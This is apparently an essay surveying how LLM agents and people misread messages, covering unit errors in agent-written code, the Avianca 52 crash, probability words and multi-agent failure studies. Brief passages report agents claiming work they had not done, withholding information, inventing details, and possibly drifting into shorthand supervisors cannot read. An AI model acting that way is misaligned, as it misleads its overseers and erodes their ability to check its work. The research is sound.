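Two quantities can have the same units but opposite sign conventions. For example, two textbook versions of the same optimisation method give one term opposite signs. In *HELIOS*, a system in which a language model works out trajectories for low-thrust spacecraft, Huang (2026) deals with this by stating in each derivation which version is in use. A programmer could define separate types for different frames or time standards, but would have to anticipate each distinction, whereas the rules for combining units are already established.

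### Unit errors in code written by LLM agents

Del Campo and colleagues gave an LLM agent the GTOC 12 problem, which required it to choose among 60,000 asteroids and plan the flights of a fleet of mining ships between 2035 and 2050. The agent wrote a program, ran it, and revised it in response to error messages from the competition's official validator. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the initial drafts. For the closest analysis, the researchers read through more than 600 iterations in which the agent continued debugging 20 of the best drafts.

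They judged mixed units and reference frames to be "the most critical and pervasive source of error". The agent's programs mixed kilometres with metres and days with seconds. Often the cause was a semantic interface mismatch between the agent's code and an outside library. The problem statement specified one set of units, a source such as JPL's ephemerides (tables of planets' positions over time) supplied values in another, and the program used those values without converting them.

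The agent was also poor at tracing these errors. In one case its program passed a distance in astronomical units to a routine that required kilometres. One astronomical unit is about 150 million km, so the routine failed. The agent responded by searching a wider range of launch dates, which couldn't help. It missed the cause even though this error, unlike the orbiter's, was enormous and made the program visibly fail.

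None of the attempts passed the validator. The researchers did not report a count for each kind of error, so "most pervasive" is their judgement, based on drafts from a single, now old model. There seems to be no rerun with newer models, so other evidence has to come from different tasks.

Models rarely get units wrong when they answer self-contained physics questions. In *CMPhysBench* (2025), a test in condensed matter physics, each of 17 models made between zero and six errors in units or dimensions, compared with more than a hundred in concepts. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists correct the questions and grading of six benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol then answered between 90 and 95 per cent of the questions correctly on the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises. *AI Buckingham* (2026) has language models identify the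 dimensions of physical quantities. Checking the answers and allowing a revision raised the success rate by 52.5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, but by only 2 points for the newer GPT-5 mini, which made few errors in dimensions to begin with.

Long programs that draw on several conventions are harder. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) tested models on scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. The instructions gave some distances in nanometres and others as multiples of the spacing between atoms in a crystal, while the script had to use ångströms. The models could handle each element separately but had trouble keeping all of them consistent. *OptArgus* (2026), a system for finding errors in optimisation models written by LLMs, lists wrong units as a distinct category of error. In its example, a program calculates a data centre's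 electricity cost by multiplying a price per kilowatt-hour by a power in kilowatts, but leaves out the length of each time slot. The program runs and gives the correct cost for one-hour slots, but a cost four times too high for 15-minute slots. F# would reject this program if the price and power had units, because their product is in money per hour and the cost must be in money.

Agents do better when engineers write the conventions down for them. In *PLUTO*, Brosius, Takubo and colleagues (2026) gave an agent documents that set out the coordinate conventions and the form of the equations for one spacecraft approaching another. For 50 requests in plain English, 94 per cent of the resulting trajectories met the stated requirements and matched the intent. These tasks were much narrower than GTOC 12, and an established solver did the numerical work, so the result can't be attributed to the documents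 alone.

Language models may also remove one obstacle to unit types, since they can write the annotations that people find tedious. Del Campo and colleagues plan to try code interpreters that keep track of physical units. How much this would help depends on whether the model labels values with the right units. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher new to the field built a simulation of graphene growth with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in April and May 2026. Claude entered the molar mass of carbon as 12 where the program needed kilograms per mole, which made carbon a thousand times too heavy. GPT set the speed of the incoming gas to 14.6 metres per second when it should have been 3.45, and the error remained after 13 further prompts. A unit checker would not have caught the wrong speed, because its unit was right. It would have caught the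 carbon error if Claude had labelled the 12 as grams per mole, but not if Claude had labelled it as kilograms per mole.

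## How does a misread sentence differ from a wrong unit?

A unit checker works because somebody has listed the units and the rules for combining them. No such list exists for sentences, and two competent readers can disagree about how urgent the same sentence is, what probability it expresses, what its terms refer to and what it leaves unsaid. People misread one another in these ways long before LLM agents did, and one of the best-documented cases is an air crash.

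### Priorities: Avianca flight 52

On the evening of 25 January 1990 a Boeing 707 of the Colombian airline Avianca ran out of fuel on its way to New York's Kennedy airport and crashed on Long Island. Of the 158 people on board, 73 died. The crew had told controllers that they needed "priority" and were running out of fuel, but they never used the word "emergency". The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the exchange from radio and cockpit recordings in its accident report, *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991).

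Because of bad weather, controllers had put the flight in holding patterns three times, for 77 minutes in all. At 20:44, during the third hold, a controller told the crew to expect clearance at 21:05. The first officer, who handled the radio, answered, "I think we need priority". The controller asked how long the plane could hold and which airport was its alternate. The first officer said that they could hold for about five minutes and that the alternate had been Boston, but "we can't do it now", because they would run out of fuel.

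A second controller was listening so he could arrange the handover to the approach controllers. He phoned them just as the first officer was explaining about Boston, and later said he hadn't heard that part. He told them the plane could hold for only five more minutes but didn't mention priority or fuel. They accepted the flight, and it had clearance to Kennedy in less than a minute.

Both controllers had taken the request to mean that the plane must leave the holding pattern within five minutes, for either Kennedy or Boston. On that reading, they had done what the crew asked. The crew probably took the quick clearance as a sign that the controllers understood their fuel state. But the flight got routine handling for the next half hour, including a full circle to space it from other traffic. At 21:09 one of the crew said in the cockpit, "they are giving us priority".

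The clearance suited both meanings of "priority", so nobody could tell from it that there were two. The greenhouse controller from the first section has the same problem at 0 °C, when it misreads the temperature but still correctly turns on the heating.

At 21:23 the first attempt to land failed in strongly changing winds. The captain said, "tell them we are in emergency". The first officer told the tower that they would try again and that "we're running out of fuel". The tower replied, "okay". The captain asked the first officer whether he had passed the message on, and he said yes. Soon afterwards an approach controller proposed sending the plane about 15 miles north-east before turning it back, and asked, "Is that fine with you and your fuel?" The first officer answered, "I guess so thank you very much." Six minutes later the engines began to fail, and he radioed that they had lost two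 of them and needed "priority".

The first officer of Avianca Flight 52 used the word "priority" when the plane had to leave a holding pattern and again 48 minutes later, when two engines had failed. The NTSB concluded that he had wrongly assumed the controllers understood the word as a request for emergency handling.

#### What should the controllers have understood?

The controllers said they would respond immediately to "Mayday", "Pan, pan, pan" or "emergency". They would do their utmost for a crew that asked for "priority", but the word did not require any specific response. Their handbook defined it as "precedence, established by order of urgency or importance", which means that one aircraft goes ahead of another but doesn't specify how urgently it needs to.

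Avianca's pilots could reasonably infer from what they had been taught that asking for priority was a serious step. Boeing had told crews in a bulletin to request "priority handling" when they had very little fuel. An Avianca captain testified that the airline's instructors had come away from Boeing's training with the impression that "priority" and "emergency" meant the same to controllers. The airline's route manual also stated that a "minimum fuel" advisory, a milder standard warning, did not imply a need for traffic priority.

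Captain Saul Pertuz, the airline's main participant in the investigation, made the strongest case for the crew. He accused the controllers of "demanding prescribed phrases and leaving the common sense out of expressing an emergency", according to the New York Times report *New Disclosure in Inquiry On Avianca Plane Crash* (Cushman, 1990). He said of the company's own instructions, "Nothing tells me here to use specific words, just to convey an idea."

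The NTSB called the controllers' assumptions reasonable and gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to manage the fuel and to communicate an emergency. But it was concerned that the controllers had attached no significance to the word "priority", and it thought a question from them might have cleared up the confusion. It also listed the lack of standard terms for low fuel as a contributing factor, and suggested, as an example, that "emergency low fuel" could mean 20 minutes of fuel remained.

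Two of the Board's members disagreed with parts of this. Christopher Hart rejected the point about terminology, because "Mayday" and "emergency" already existed and the pilots had failed to use them. Jim Burnett accepted the probable cause but voted against the report, which he thought neglected the failings of air traffic control, including the tower's failure to pass on the crew's remark about fuel. Colombia's aviation authority wanted the cause to include the controllers' handling of the flight. It argued that the full circle was really another hold, which the controllers imposed without notice on a crew that had already asked for priority.

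On Hart's view, the crash resembles the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, because a convention existed and one side departed from it. The majority also finds a gap in the convention, which makes the crash partly resemble the Ariane 5 failure. The Boeing bulletin complicates Hart's view, because it means the first officer was following one written convention while departing from another. But the captain did order him to declare an emergency, so at least one person in the cockpit knew the stronger word.

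The controllers' interpretation is easier to defend in the first exchange. A crew that could hold for five minutes and got its clearance in one had apparently received what it asked for. Their interpretation is harder to defend after the failed landing, when "running out of fuel" could no longer mean that the crew wanted to leave a queue. It is doubtful that a better reading would have helped by then. The NTSB thought the accident may already have been inevitable, since the engines began to fail about seven minutes later.

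The misreading was also only one of several causes. The crew had already used the fuel they needed to reach Boston when they first asked for priority, and the NTSB found that landing on the first attempt would have prevented the accident.

### Words of degree

"Priority" expresses a rank. Words such as "likely" and "possible" stand for a quantity, so researchers can measure how far apart two readers are.

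In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to place eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", on a probability scale from 0 to 100. Each model answered each question ten times. They compared the answers with Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz's 1990 synthesis of 20 studies of how people interpret such words.

The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was at "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Perhaps few people mean 37 by it, since some read "possible" as close to zero and others as close to 50.

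Suppose a monitoring agent reports that a leak is "possible", meaning a 37 per cent chance, and the receiving agent takes it to mean 51 per cent. The receiving agent's rule is to shut the pipeline if the chance of a leak is above 45 per cent, so it shuts a pipeline that should have stayed open. If the limit had been 30 or 60 per cent, the misreading would not have changed the decision.

Models also gave most of the other words higher numbers than people did. For example, the numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" would add up to 100 if the words were exact complements, but they add up to 85 for people and about 96 for the models. A person who reads "side effects are unlikely" in a model's answer will therefore tend to assume a lower risk than the model assigns to the word.

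In a second version of the test, Petridis and colleagues asked models to explain each number briefly. Most models then varied less across attempts but differed more from one another. Explaining seems to make a model more consistent in its own reading, which does little to help two agents whose readings differ. For the word "possible", however, several frontier models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, varied more when they had to explain their answers. The researchers suggest that explaining brings out the word's competing meanings, but ten answers per model were too few to test whether the answers fell into two groups.

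#### Can a model decode its own words?

The definition of a semantic interface mismatch assumes that each side can decode what it encodes. Petridis and colleagues tested this assumption by giving a model a number and asking for a word or short phrase to describe it, then asking the same model in a separate query which number that phrase stands for.

The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27.7 for the small model Llama 3 8B. Llama and three other models did worse than a program that always answered 50, which would be wrong by 25 points on average.

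Part of the loss is unavoidable, because a model that answers with only a few different numbers has to round. Suppose it uses k values, spread evenly over the scale. Each value covers a stretch 100/k wide, and the average distance from a point in that stretch to its middle is a quarter of the width:

smallest possible average error = (100/k) ÷ 4 = 25/k

GPT-5.5 used 15 values, which accounts for about 1.7 points of its error. The other 2.8 points came from values badly placed on the scale or from inconsistent use of the words. So even the best model in the study can lose some meaning in a message to itself, such as a note that an agent saves to memory and reads later.

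#### Choosing the word

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) looked at the sender's side in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. They gave sets of probabilities from a simulated forecast to nine models, most of them small. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the forecast was.

Given the same prompt again, the models usually chose the same phrase, but their choices followed the numbers less well. The researchers counted it as a violation if, for example, a model called one forecast "likely" and a more probable one "unlikely". The scores were especially poor for uncertainty. The subject of the forecast alone also affected both consistency and calibration. The prompts presented the numbers as predictions about floods, cancer, allergic reactions, gambling, restaurants or sightings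 of the northern lights. When the researchers supplied the exact statistics, so that the models no longer had to work them out, the subject mattered less but the miscalibration remained, which suggests that the models' weakness is in choosing the words.

A receiver's existing beliefs also affect how it interprets a message. Petridis and colleagues discuss a 2024 study by Belem and colleagues, in which models gave the same expression a higher probability when it was attached to a statement they took to be true. People do this too, but much less. An agent that already expects a leak may read "a leak is possible" as a stronger warning than one that does not.

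### Terms and the scope of a task

Anthropic's June 2025 post *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a feature in which a lead Claude agent divides a research question among subagents. According to ZenML's summary, *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*, early versions allowed instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". In the ByteByteGo example from the first section, one subagent then researched 2021 while two others duplicated each other's searches on 2025.

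None of the subagents mistook the dictionary meaning of a word, but they differed over what "the semiconductor shortage" referred to. The phrase presupposes that there is only one shortage, and the instruction doesn't specify which. The 2021 shortage is a natural candidate because it was so widely known, but someone who asks for research may well want to know about the present.

The duplicated searches are a problem of scope. The two subagents read the term the same way, but neither was told which part of the topic to search. Comparing only their readings would not have revealed the problem, because two receivers can agree on what a message means and still fail to do what the sender needs.

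The remedy was a fuller instruction that gives each subagent an objective to narrow the term, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries to settle the scope of its task. The evidence is an anecdote from one system, but the wording of the original instruction makes it easy to see how both readings arose.

A model can also misinterpret the task itself. In the study of probability words, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B had to give the probability that "almost certain" conveys. In some trials it instead estimated how likely the text of the prompt, with its nested quotation marks, was to appear in ordinary writing. In one of these trials it answered 1. A program that received only that number would interpret "almost certain" as almost impossible. The researchers could see the mistake only because they had asked the model for a reason.

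An agent can also misread a permission as an order. Reid and colleagues cite xAI's chatbot Grok, whose standing instructions said that it "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. Grok appeared to take this as a directive to be politically incorrect.

### Unstated context

A sentence relies on what the sender assumes the reader knows. The controllers' messages to the crew of Flight 52 may also include an example of this.

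When controllers put a plane in a holding pattern, they give it an "expect further clearance" time. The Avianca crew received 20:30, then 20:39, then 21:05. Controllers treat such a time as an estimate, meant to tell the pilots when to begin their approach if the radio fails. The NTSB thought the crew might have taken the times as firm commitments and kept waiting for the next one while they burned the fuel that would have taken them to Boston, but it could not establish this. If so, the crew misunderstood what controllers use the time for, even though the number and its unit were correct and 20:39 was the same moment for everyone.

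Reid and colleagues give the example of one LLM agent telling another to "set the counter". The receiver may choose a different counter or a different value from the one the sender had in mind. A person might notice the missing details and ask, but an LLM agent, they write, may hallucinate them. They do not measure how often this happens.

Something similar appears in the transcripts of Petridis and colleagues, who asked GPT-5.4 nano to explain what probability "impossible" conveys. The model sometimes reasoned correctly towards zero. In other trials it answered 50 per cent, "given no additional context", and in at least one it answered 90. When it answered 50, it seems to have used a default because it found no event that the word described.

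An invented detail is harder to spot than a missing one, because the answer looks complete. If the second agent reports that it has set the counter to 10, a reader can't tell from the report whether the 10 was in the message or the agent invented it.

### Conversion, constancy and blame

Once the orbiter's navigators knew about the unit error, they could repair every figure in the file by multiplying it by 4.45.

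The same approach fails for probability words. Multiplying by 0.73 would turn the models' 51 for "possible" into the human 37, but it would also turn "certain" from 100 into 73, although people and models agree about "certain". Subtracting 14 would also fail, because "impossible" would become −14. An engineer could keep a table with a separate correction for each word, but every pair of models would need its own table, and a change of subject could still shift the values. For "priority" or "the semiconductor shortage", there is no number to correct.

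A unit error is also constant. Suppose that three firings had true impulses of 20, 45 and 90 newton-seconds:

In the file: 4.5, 10.1 and 20.2

File ÷ true value: 0.225, 0.224 and 0.224, or about 1/4.45 each time

Anyone with an independent measurement of the firings would get the same ratio three times. Real measurements are noisy, so the individual ratios would scatter, but their average would settle near 0.225 as the firings accumulated. Repetition exposes this kind of error. (Celsius and Fahrenheit differ by a formula instead of a ratio, but the formula is just as fixed.)

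For a sentence, the notation from the first section needs one more term. The navigation software computed d_B(m), which depends only on the message m. A reader computes something more like d_B(m, c), where c is the rest of the reader's context, such as its role, the earlier messages and what it expects to hear. A reader can therefore interpret the same sentence correctly in one exchange and incorrectly in the next. The controllers took "priority" to mean that the plane had to leave the holding pattern soon. That interpretation was close enough to get the plane out of the pattern, but much too weak for a plane that might not have fuel for a second attempt to land.

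Averaging over many such exchanges gives a failure rate but no correction factor. One end-to-end test would have exposed the orbiter's unit error for every firing, but a test with one sentence shows mainly that the receiver understood that sentence in that context.

It can also be harder to tell who made the mistake when a sentence is misread. The orbiter's specification required newton-seconds, so investigators could say which program was wrong. For flight 52, the controllers' handbook and Boeing's bulletin supported different answers, and people who had studied the same recordings disagreed about how much blame the controllers deserved. For "research the semiconductor shortage", there seems to have been no document that could settle whether the lead agent's instruction was vague or a subagent read it carelessly.

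If engineers can't tell which side departed from the convention, they can't tell which side to blame or fix. Giving the subagents fuller instructions was practical because the engineers could change what the lead agent wrote. The change helped, but that doesn't show that the original instruction was at fault. The problem would also have been solved if the subagents had all read short instructions the way the lead agent meant them.

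### In favour of free text

The thruster file gave the navigation software a number without any other information that could reveal the wrong unit. Sentences usually contain some redundant information, which can reveal an error. If a message proposes a meeting on "Tuesday 3 March 2027", a reader with a calendar can see that something is wrong, because that day is a Wednesday. A program that receives only "2027-03-03" can't detect the mistake because it has no weekday to check against the date.

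The controllers of flight 52 had clues of this kind. "Priority" was vague, but the crew also said they could hold for only five minutes, could no longer reach Boston and, after the failed landing, were running out of fuel. Any of these could have corrected the controllers' reading of the word. Free text also lets the sender report a situation that no designer of a message format foresaw, and lets the receiver ask for clarification. One of the NTSB's first recommendations after the crash was to brief controllers on the need to question unclear messages that might signal an emergency.

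The means of correction help only if someone uses them and they work. A controller did ask about the fuel, and the answer was "I guess so". Reid and colleagues argue that LLM agents are worse than people at this, because an agent typically accepts a dubious result as a premise where a human colleague might question it. In their invented example, a forecasting agent reads "10.5K" on a chart as "105K". The purchasing, production and shipping agents then each act on a tenfold increase in demand, although any of them could have compared the figure with earlier orders. The example shows how such a cascade could work but is not evidence of how common it is.

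### Should agents exchange internal states instead?

Some researchers think that agents should not use human language with one another at all. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, start from the fact that a language model computes with long lists of numbers, called vectors, rather than with words. It turns text into vectors, transforms them step by step, and converts the result back into text only at the end.

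Agent A uses a function f to convert its internal state, h_A, into a text message, f(h_A). Agent B must then compute an estimate, ĥ, of A's state from the text. Many different states produce the same sentence, so f has no exact inverse, and ĥ will almost never equal h_A.

For example, a state made up of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits. One word piece from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so A would need nearly 4,000 word pieces to spell out a single state.

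Zhou and colleagues add that the losses accumulate over a conversation. They express the total as a sum over all the steps t, averaged over the agents:

L = Σ ‖h_t − ĥ_t‖²

The term inside the sum is the squared distance between the real state and the estimate. They conclude that better prompts will not solve the problem, and that developers should consider training models from the start to coordinate and to communicate in a structured form. More directly, A could send h_A itself. In the invented blackout from the first section, the grid agent might then have sent its knowledge that the substation was still fragile along with the word "stable".

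The argument shows that text loses information, but it doesn't show that text causes failures. The formula counts every difference between the two states, including those that don't affect what B does. L is also a sum of squared distances, so it can't go down, and it would keep growing even if each message cleared up part of a misunderstanding. To show that agents drift apart, one would have to show that the individual terms get larger.

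In practice, separately trained models also have no common code for their internal states. As a toy example, suppose that A stores the urgency of a medical case in the first position and its severity in the second, and B does the reverse. A's state (0.9, 0.2) stands for an urgent but mild case, but B reads it as a severe case that can wait. This is also a semantic interface mismatch, but there are no surplus words that might reveal it. Real states are much longer, seldom reserve one position for one concept, and can differ in length between models.

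Somebody therefore has to train a mapping from A's states to B's. The mapping converts states as the factor 4.45 would have converted units for the orbiter, but it is only approximate, and a new version of either model may require a new one. Zhou and colleagues themselves cite research that found differences in how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 separate meanings. No mapping can convey a distinction that A makes if B has no state for it. Exchanging states is most plausible between copies of one model, which need no mapping, or between models that developers have trained together. It is least plausible between agents from different companies, which can already exchange English.

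People would also find it harder to supervise such agents. Zhou and colleagues accept that natural language makes agents easier to interpret and oversee. Reid and colleagues warn that even agents that begin with ordinary words may drift towards a shorthand their supervisors can't follow if they adapt their messages for efficiency or influence. Vectors would be unreadable from the first message. After the crash of flight 52, investigators could play back the tapes, hear the word "priority" and ask controllers and airline staff what they took it to mean. If the recording were 4,096 numbers, they would first have to turn it into words, which would lose information just as f does.

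## How often do misread messages make agent teams fail?

Nobody seems to have measured how often misread messages make teams of LLM agents fail. Unlike the investigators of flight 52, researchers usually have only the messages and the outcome, with no record of how the receiving agent understood each message. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 narrow the range of plausible answers, and on balance they suggest that misreading isn't the main cause of failure.

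A message can also contribute to a failure without being misread. It can get lost, arrive too late, or be false, as when an agent reports work it hasn't done. The receiver can also understand a message but ignore it.

### Pairs of agents with and without messages

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The two features were compatible, but in about three-quarters of the tasks the reference solutions made conflicting changes to the code. Each agent worked on its own copy of the program and saw only its own assignment, but it could message its partner in ordinary English at any time. Software then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features.

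The researchers also had a single agent implement both features, and had pairs work without any messages:

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |

The reported overall success rate for pairs is 25 per cent, about half the solo rate. Both models date from 2025 and coding agents have improved greatly since, so a current pair might do much better.

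Pairs without messages failed about as often as pairs with them, so misread messages can't explain why two agents did so much worse than one. Misread messages may still have made some pairs fail, because the table shows only the net effect. The two columns would look the same if messages helped about as many pairs as they misled.

Messages helped the agents avoid conflicting edits. When the researchers used only a standard merge to combine the edits, GPT-5 pairs passed the tests on 20 per cent of tasks with messages and 14 per cent without. The full evaluation also tried two automatic ways of resolving conflicts, which brought the pairs without messages up to the same level as those with them. So the messages mostly prevented conflicts that software could resolve afterwards.

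One pair of agents that failed exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about which lines each would edit. They were extending a function that sorts items into groups, and one new option, which should have defaulted to False, controlled whether "CA" and "ca" belong in the same group. The agent responsible for the option mentioned that it should match an existing sort function, but its partner reported the default as True, and neither noticed the discrepancy. The partner may have misunderstood the remark about the sort function, overlooked it, or made a slip in its own report. The log doesn't show which happened, and only the first would be a misreading.

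### The causes that researchers assign afterwards

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand to find out why pairs failed, and gave each run a main cause. They attributed 26 per cent to communication, such as a question that got no answer, and 32 per cent to commitment, where an agent didn't do what it had promised. The largest group, at 42 per cent, was expectation, where one agent had clearly said what it was doing and its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist. With only 50 runs, the true share of this group could plausibly be between 29 and 56 per cent.

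In a larger study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), human experts read logs from several multi-agent systems and listed 14 kinds of failure. When they labelled logs independently, they agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model, which agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.77, then applied the list to 1,642 logs from seven systems.

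About 32 per cent of the failures fell under "inter-agent misalignment", a category made up of six kinds of failure, none of which is misreading a message. The closest is failing to ask for clarification, at 6.8 per cent. The most common, at 13.2 per cent, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its own action, which need not involve another agent's message. The other four are drifting off the task, restarting the conversation, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot test of how well agents can work out what other agents know and intend, describes the category as covering agents that do not correctly "track, interpret, or respond to" one another, but the 32 per cent figure doesn't show how many of the failures were errors of interpretation.

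*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed breakdown. The researchers ran 7,300 tasks, most of them as debates. Typically, three, five or seven agents answered the same question independently, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revised their own for up to five rounds. The agents used open-weight models, some of them small. The researchers studied the 3,211 runs that went beyond one round and ended with a wrong answer. Language models summarised each of these runs, tagged what went wrong and sorted the tags into categories. One run could have several labels.

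Some 94.9 per cent of the failed runs had a problem with recovery, meaning that the group didn't repair an error or make use of a correction. In 83.4 per cent there was a problem with consensus, such as agreeing too early. Labels that mention misreading were much rarer:

| Study | Label closest to misreading | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Khatua and colleagues | Partner's clear message had no effect on the agent's plans | 42% of 50 failed runs |
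| Cemri and colleagues | Agent failed to ask for clarification | 6.8% of failures |
| Pitre and colleagues | Agents misinterpreted the question | 351 of 3,211 failed runs (10.9%) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Agents interpreted the task or its terms differently | 98 (3.1%) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Group treated different answers as the same | 55 (1.7%) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Agents misread a tool result or other evidence | 14 (0.4%) |

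The last four rows suggest that misreading is not the main cause. Together, these labels cover at most 518 runs, or 16 per cent, and fewer if any run has more than one of them. The most common of the four also concerns the original question, which came from the researchers, not from another agent.

Two other results support this. In these runs, the agents corrected differing interpretations and misread questions relatively easily, whereas premature agreement tended to last until the final round. When the researchers let agents retrieve evidence, the failure rate on two sets of questions fell from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Many of those teams had apparently failed because they lacked facts that understanding one another better would not have supplied.

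### Could the labels hide misreadings?

The figure of 94.9 per cent is less informative than it looks because the sample included only runs that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. Almost every such run contains an error that the group failed to repair. The recovery label describes how a failure continued but not how it began. If one agent misunderstood another in the second round, and the others adopted its answer without anyone correcting it, the run would count as both a recovery failure and a consensus failure. It would count as a misreading only if the labelling model detected the misunderstanding and tagged it separately.

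The instructions to the labelling model made this less likely. Their ten example tags included "premature consensus", "ignored evidence" and "overconfidence", but none for misinterpreting a message. A later step gave each tag a single detailed label, with instructions to choose the main failure and not a secondary detail.

The wording of the labelling prompt seems to affect the counts. Pitre and colleagues labelled 500 debates that had ended with a correct answer, using a prompt that asked for errors without revealing the outcome. They found communication errors in 34.6 per cent of them, compared with 18.4 per cent of comparable failed debates labelled with an earlier prompt. The researchers attribute most of the difference to minor problems that were labelled under the second prompt but not the first, so successful groups probably don't communicate worse than failed ones.

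Some broad labels could also include misreadings. The most common detailed label, "persistent wrong framing after correction", appears in 62.1 per cent of the failed runs. It applies when agents keep their original interpretation after someone offers a correction or another way of seeing the problem. An agent might do this because it rejected the correction or because it misread the correction as consistent with its mistaken view, and the two cases look the same in the log.

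The 42 per cent in *CooperBench* is ambiguous in the same way. An agent that proceeds as if its partner's code won't exist may have misread the partner's message, or it may have understood the message and lost track of it while working on its own task. Khatua and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that models have learned to distrust statements they can't verify, and an agent can't check its partner's work without access to the partner's copy of the program.

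A failure caused by a difference in convention can be classified as something else, as in an example from Cemri and colleagues. An agent that operates a phone app knows that the username has to be a phone number but doesn't tell the supervising agent, which keeps supplying a username in the wrong format until the task fails. This fits the definition of a semantic interface mismatch because the two agents attach different meanings to "username". Cemri and colleagues use the case to illustrate withheld information, which is also correct, since one more message would have prevented the failure.

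Some evidence suggests that the labels don't miss a large group of failures. Pitre and colleagues had three people read each of 200 failed runs and describe what went wrong before they saw the list of categories. Of the errors they described, 93.4 per cent matched one of the list's detailed labels. But when an agent doesn't act on a correction, neither a human reader nor a language model can tell from the log whether the agent misunderstood it.

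The debates also gave agents few chances to misread one another in a way that mattered. Every agent had the original question, and most messages consisted of an answer, a confidence score and a short explanation. An agent that misunderstood another agent's explanation could still work the problem out for itself. When an orchestrator delegates work, the receiver may have only the message, as with the subagents that had to research "the semiconductor shortage". Misreadings may be more common there, so the low counts in the debate study are weak evidence about delegation, even though they are good evidence about debates.

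### What happens when a message arrives damaged

Researchers can cause failures deliberately instead of waiting for them and labelling them. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, ranging from online shopping to repairing software. Their program intercepted a message before the next agent read it, then deleted part of the message, altered its content, replaced it with an old one, delayed it or removed it.

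In the main experiment, the program damaged or blocked a message in 15,882 runs, and 80.2 per cent of these ended in failure. For 8,335 failures, the researchers had complete records of whether anything had reacted to the fault when it occurred. In 20.7 per cent of them nothing had, which makes these silent failures in the sense used since the first section. The share depended strongly on what had happened to the message:

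| Fault | Failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message in place of the new one | 10.0% |
| Request for work lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost on its way to the next agent | 0% |
| Message missed its deadline | 0% |

The software that runs the agents can detect a missing message, but an agent that receives an incomplete one may simply carry on. In one run, a message about a Reddit task lost three required pieces of evidence, and the agent responsible for checking the evidence accepted what was left. The final answer matched the expected text, but the run failed because the task also required supporting evidence. Some of the failures in the table are therefore correct answers that lacked proper support.

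The overall figure of 20.7 per cent depends on which faults the researchers chose to introduce. Missing content accounted for 69.6 per cent of the silent failures, so an experiment with more faults of that kind would have had a higher overall rate. The figure also does not measure how often messages get damaged in ordinary use, because the researchers introduced the faults themselves.

More importantly for the question here, the experiment changed messages and not how agents read them. With the notation from the first section, the two problems are:

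Misreading: B receives m = e_A(x), but d_B(m) ≠ x

Injected fault: B receives m′ instead of m

In the first case, all the information arrives, and a different receiver might have interpreted it correctly. In the second, information the receiver needs is lost, so even one that shared the sender's convention exactly would go wrong.

The results carry over to misreadings only by analogy. Like a message with missing content, a misread message is well formed and so doesn't cause the software to stop, which suggests that misreadings would often be silent. How often is hard to guess, because a misreading can resemble either missing or altered content, and altered content produced silent failures at only about a third of the rate of missing content. Overlooking an unstated condition is like receiving a message with a gap, while taking "stable" to mean "fixed" is like receiving one with a wrong word.

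The harm also varied between tasks. In the most robust of the three team structures, altered content made 99.6 per cent of the shopping runs fail but only 3.1 per cent of the software-repair runs. Missing content made 53.0 per cent of the shopping runs fail and all of the software-repair runs. Two teams that misread messages equally often could therefore fail at very different rates, depending on whether their tasks relied on the part they misread.

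A remedy that works for damaged messages may do nothing to prevent misreadings. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found that teams succeeded in 53.0 per cent of the runs with a fault when the agent that gathered the evidence also sent a copy directly to the agent that made the final decision, compared with about 3 per cent when it did not. The copy helps because it bypasses the point where the message was lost or altered. But if the final agent misunderstands a term in the evidence, it will probably misunderstand the same term in the copy.

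### What a study of misreading would have to record

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to having the records that such a study needs. It covers more than 2,500 runs with much newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had its own private documents and tools. The researchers could compare each agent's statements with logs of what it had and did.

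They found that agents often acted on mistaken beliefs about other agents. For example, an agent working on an antitrust case reported that an expert's report had not been "provided", when another agent had it and nobody had asked for it. No agent in any run fetched a document again or queried a source again to test another agent's factual claim. Many of these mistakes about other agents weren't misread messages, since in the antitrust case, for example, there was no message to misread.

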